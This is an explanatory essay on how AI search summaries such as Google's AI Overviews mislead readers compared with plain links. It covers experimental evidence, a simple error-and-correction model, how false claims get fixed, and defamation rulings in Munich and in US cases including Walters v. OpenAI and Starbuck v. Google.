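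People's attitudes moved towards the summary they had read by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. If one person had read a summary about benefits and another had read none, the first would have the more favourable attitude about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect. Summaries about harms also shifted what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries about benefits had no clear effect on either. Placing the summary at the top made a further small difference, but only to attitudes.

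The experiment measured persuasion rather than error, since someone can reasonably change their mind after reading an accurate summary. It also didn't test whether the same words from a human writer would have been as persuasive. The results are still relevant to errors of emphasis, such as an Overview that treats a conspiracy theory as one side of a debate.

### Which route leaves more people wrong?

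Most of the evidence so far comes from cases where the summary was wrong, which makes summaries look worse than links. Most summaries are right, and people who read them save time. In a small study, *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) also found signs that a summary of the top five results made searching less mentally demanding, and its other results tended to favor the summary too.

People also reach wrong answers when they use links. In Bink and colleagues' experiment, a third of the people who saw only links got their medical question wrong, partly because of the search results. About 40% of the extracts contained only a "yes" and 19% only a "no", although "no" was correct for two of the three treatments. People also strongly preferred to click on results that said "yes". Aslett and colleagues found that searching could make people more likely to believe a false news story.

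A fair comparison has to include both how often each route gives a wrong answer and how often readers catch it. If a route gives a wrong answer with probability e, and readers catch a share c of those errors, then

share of people misled = e × (1 − c)

The table applies this to 1,000 people, using invented numbers.

| | Wrong answers | Share that readers catch | People misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links, hurried readers | 150 | 40% | 90 |
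| Links, careful readers | 150 | 60% | 60 |
| Summary | 90 | 10% | 81 |
| More accurate summary | 50 | 10% | 45 |

The summary with 90 errors misleads fewer people than the links do if readers are hurried, but more if they are careful. The more accurate summary misleads fewer people than the links in both cases, even though its readers catch almost none of its errors. If readers catch 40% of errors from links and 10% of errors from summaries, a summary misleads fewer people as long as it is wrong less than two-thirds as often as the links (0.6/0.9).

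Readers can also reject answers that are right. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who thought a question was too hard for a chatbot were better at rejecting its wrong answers, but they rejected correct ones as well. If r is the share of correct answers that readers reject, the share who end up without the right answer is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × r

For the summary with 90 errors, a rejection rate of 5% would add about 46 people to the 81 it misled. So general distrust of AI can do more harm than good when most answers are right.

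In the car experiment, people using the model were wrong on 4.7% of the ordinary choices and 53% of those like the Toyota one. People using links were wrong on 7.7% and 7%. By these figures, the two tools would produce equal numbers of mistakes if about 6% of choices were like the Toyota one. With a larger share, links would produce fewer. But the difference on the ordinary choices may have been due to chance, in which case the model had no advantage in accuracy and only saved time.

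The medical experiment suggests the opposite. Of the people who saw only links, 34% answered incorrectly, compared with 57% of those who saw a wrong overview. Bink and colleagues didn't test a correct overview, but if 10% of people who read one still answered incorrectly, overviews would have to be wrong slightly more than half the time to leave more people mistaken than links did.

These break-even points, 6% and 51%, are far apart mainly because of the links. Car dimensions are easy to look up, so people with links were nearly always right, whereas the search results on medical treatments were misleading. In Oumi's test, about 9% of AI Overviews gave a wrong answer to difficult factual questions, a rate between the two points. Overviews might therefore leave people worse informed about the size of a car and better informed about back pain, though the error rate won't be the same for both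 subjects.

Most error studies provide only part of the data this calculation needs. Xu and colleagues counted unsupported claims in AI Overviews, but note that they didn't measure whether readers came to believe the errors. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) compared search engines, language models and AI overviews on factual questions. It found that their ranking changed when uncertain answers and non-answers counted as errors, and that all three did better when the right answer was "yes". But it didn't assess what people concluded from the systems' answers.

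Agarwal and Sen's method could fill much of this gap. Their extension already shows AI Overviews to some people and hides them from others, on searches that people make for their own reasons. Researchers could count the mistaken beliefs in each group by also asking participants what they had concluded from those searches and checking the answers.

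## Who corrects the error, and who is liable for it?

Suppose visitors keep turning up at the Wexcombe Clock Museum on Mondays, when it is closed, because they read the wrong hours on Google. The museum's options depend on whether those hours are on a page that somebody else wrote or only in Google's summary.

### Correcting a page and correcting a generated answer

If the visitors clicked a link to the old travel page, the museum can ask that site's owner to change the hours. Google's extract will change after Googlebot next downloads the page. If the owner doesn't reply, Google can rank the page lower or remove it from the results, though people can still reach it in other ways. The same steps work for a featured snippet, because Google copied the text from a page that somebody can edit.

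An AI Overview that repeated the travel page's error may also improve once the owner fixes the page, unless the model takes the old hours from another page. But if the Overview gave Wexcombe the hours of the other town's museum, every page involved may already be correct. The museum might help by adding a sentence to its website that distinguishes it from its namesake, but only Google can change the Overview directly.

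Google could stop using the other museum's page as a source for questions about Wexcombe. It could also filter the output, for instance by showing no Overview for searches that include the museum's name, although this would also remove correct Overviews. It could change the model instead, but that takes longer and affects answers to unrelated questions. A chatbot that works without search has no sources to change, so its developer has to filter the output or change the model.

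It is also hard to tell whether a correction has worked. A web page keeps its wording until someone edits it, but Xu and colleagues found that Overviews for the same query are almost never identical from one day to the next. The museum might see the right hours on Tuesday while a traveller who phrases the question differently still gets the wrong ones.

A lawsuit in Illinois suggests how long such errors can continue, if its allegations are true. James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that he complained to Google in May 2025 about Overviews that falsely said he was serving a life sentence. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he also alleges that Google privately apologised, but that an Overview repeated the claim in June 2026. Another called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July, and a third called him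 a "former drug-dealing kingpin" in September. Keene denies ever having sold guns or been a kingpin.

### The Munich case

In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house together with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. One AI Overview answered that yes, the publisher was known for dubious business practices. Another, six days later, answered that yes, there were signs of scams.

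The Overviews connected the publisher and one of its subsidiaries with unrelated companies. They listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into subscriptions they didn't know they were buying, and advised readers what to do about it. Both Overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different business and didn't mention the publishers, so the software had merged them with another company.

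The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and also sent the letter by email. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. The Overviews eventually changed, and a newer one warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

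The publishers still won most of their case. On 28 May, in case 26 O 869/26, Munich Regional Court I (2026) issued a temporary injunction that prohibits Google from repeating most of the claims and allows fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court didn't accept the new wording as enough because Google hadn't given a formal promise backed by a penalty, and nobody could rule out that its algorithms would produce the old claims again.

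Google mainly argued that it runs a search engine and that an Overview only displays other people's information. That defence would have given it considerable protection. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that search engines don't have to check pages before listing them, because people need search engines to make sense of the internet and a general duty to check could put search engines out of business. A search engine has to act only after someone notifies it of a violation that is obvious at first glance. In 2013 the same court had held Google responsible in principle for its autocomplete suggestions, which its own software composes, but required it to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The European Union's Digital Services Act also limits the liability of companies that store or transmit other people's content.

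The Munich court decided that none of this protected the Overviews, because they were Google's own statements. They answered the question in new wording, and their arrangement into a verdict, a list of features and some advice did not come from any of the linked pages. Most importantly, no linked page connected the publishers with the other companies.

The reasons for protecting links didn't apply either. Google can't investigate every page it lists, but it can compare an Overview with the pages it was based on, without contacting anyone. A search engine also works without Overviews, so liability for them wouldn't stop people from using the internet. And the publishers had nobody else to sue, since the claims didn't appear on the linked pages. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the victims of less obvious ones would have no remedy.

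*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as far from ordinary. The theory may also cover more than invented connections. Google pointed to real customer reviews that complained about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor service, and some of the prohibited claims may have come from reviews like these. One such claim was that the publisher failed to unlock digital content customers had paid for. The court replied that anonymous reviews didn't prove the claims, and that Google had adopted the claims by writing its own statements from the reviews. On that reasoning, a company can be liable for errors its model passes on as well as for those it creates.

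The publishers lost on two points. The first was the claim that they worked with a particular debt collection company. They hadn't shown that it was false, and the court didn't consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it was true. The second was an accusation that neither Overview contained, though readers might have inferred it. The court refused to prohibit it because Google isn't responsible for every opinion that readers form.

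### Google's argument that users can check

Google also argued that readers can check the information in the linked sources and know not to trust AI output blindly. The court accepted that readers may be able to check. But people who make a false statement are normally liable for it even if further research would disprove it.

German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages. Because some people read only the headline, a newspaper is responsible for a headline that makes a complete statement by itself, whatever the article inside adds. The court found that the Overviews also made complete statements by themselves, with no indication that they might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check them. It added that Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to open all the links.

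People rarely open the sources that a summary cites, so a legal rule that relied on readers to check them would leave most errors uncorrected.

Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* describes a statement to Reuters in which Google maintained that the case concerned narrow, specific errors and not the basic operation of AI Overviews. No appeal decision appears to have come out by early December 2026. A court of first instance issued the injunction in urgent proceedings, so other German courts are free to disagree with it.

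### Protection for links in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cites Goddard v. Google, a 2009 case in which a user sued over other companies' advertisements and Google won on this basis. If a search engine links to a page that falsely calls someone a murderer, the search engine is usually protected too, and the injured person has to sue the page's author. Unlike the German rule for links, this protection generally continues even after the search engine learns that the statement is false.

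Section 230 protects a company from liability only for information that someone else provides. It defines a provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it, which seems to include a company whose own model wrote the text. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, argues that Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. That doesn't make such cases easy to win, because the person suing still has to prove defamation.

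### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Lambert explains in *Defamation in the AI Age* that Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024. But in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

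*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a later ruling from Delaware, describes the Georgia court's reasoning as Google presented it. The court asked whether a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could have been misled, and whether Riehl actually believed the claim. Both answers favoured OpenAI, which had shown that its users received warnings about errors. Riehl also had doubts and didn't accept what ChatGPT had written.

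Walters also had to show that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that the company had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it could hallucinate. The court wanted more specific evidence and found none "that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that this output would probably be false. People suing over a language model's output will often struggle to provide such evidence. Nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does, so unless someone has already complained about the same falsehood, perhaps no employee could have known about it.

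The result depended heavily on the circumstances. ChatGPT gave the false statement to one sceptical journalist who had chosen to use a chatbot, whereas an AI Overview can reach many people who only meant to search, and some of them will believe it.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers told the staff they had searched Google and read that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The company's complaint alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the claim.

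Wolf River's case would therefore be stronger than Walters', because it can point to readers who apparently believed the statement and to business it lost as a result. Its complaint also more closely resembles the Munich case, since both concern Overviews that cite pages that don't contain the false claim.

Wolf River sued in a Minnesota state court on 11 March 2025, and the case then moved to federal court. In July 2025 the company asked for it to be sent back to the state court. That request was still pending when Lambert wrote about it, and no court appears to have ruled since on whether Google is liable.

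### Complaints made before the false statement

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, is suing Google over 22 statements by its AI products, including invented criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault. Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice, which in US law means that the people responsible at Google knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

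Starbuck says he complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 and wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements date from 14 August or later. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have stopped them, they might supply the knowledge that was missing in Walters' case. Judge Adams refused to dismiss the lawsuit in July 2026. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the test Google took from Georgia, doesn't require proof that a reader believed the statement.

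This was a limited victory, because at that stage a Delaware court asks only whether a claim could possibly succeed. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and having an engineered bias against him. Google objected that Starbuck calls the AI unreliable and then relies on its output. The objection is strong, because a language model can make up a user count as easily as a criminal conviction, but the judge left the matter for the evidence stage. Claims Journal (2026) reports that she avoided ruling on the new legal issues the case raises. Google had assumed, for the purposes of its motion, that AI output can be defamatory.

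### What a warning is worth

In Keene's case, Google argued that its Overviews weren't statements of fact because a disclaimer told readers that AI "may include mistakes". Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge let part of the lawsuit proceed in September 2026 and treated whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed fact. Adams also declined to consider Google's warnings in the Starbuck case, because she had no evidence of what they looked like or who had seen them.

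A warning can help a company, as it did in Georgia, but a US court may first consider its wording, its position on the screen and whether the reader saw it. A warning next to the false sentence should count for more than one on a help page. Even a prominent warning is of limited use to readers if it appears with every answer, because it doesn't tell them which answers are wrong.

### Pointing to a statement and making one

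A link points to a statement that somebody else made and can be held liable for. The Munich court treated an Overview as Google's own statement, at least where it adds claims or combines material in a new way. The US rulings have focused on whether readers believed the output and whether the company was at fault. The Munich publishers didn't have to prove fault because they sought an injunction, not damages. The same Overview might therefore lead to an injunction in Germany and a failed claim for damages in the United States.

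None of these rulings deals with a summary that accurately reports a false claim and names its source, such as "According to a travel page from 2025, the museum is open on Mondays." Such a summary is closer to pointing readers to a source than anything in the Munich Overviews, but the model still selected the claim and generated the sentence. The Overview that described Keene as having received a life sentence also cited Wikipedia, but he alleges that the article contained no such claim.

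It is also unclear how thoroughly a company must correct a false claim that can return in different words. Some lawsuits that might have helped answer such questions end early. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google over a summary that he said falsely identified him as a sex offender, but he ended the case in August 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

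All these lawsuits are about damage to someone's reputation. Wrong opening hours can keep visitors away from a museum and waste a traveller's day, but they don't normally defame anyone. The Wexcombe museum can ask Google to fix the Overview, but neither it nor the traveller could use the Munich ruling to force a correction.
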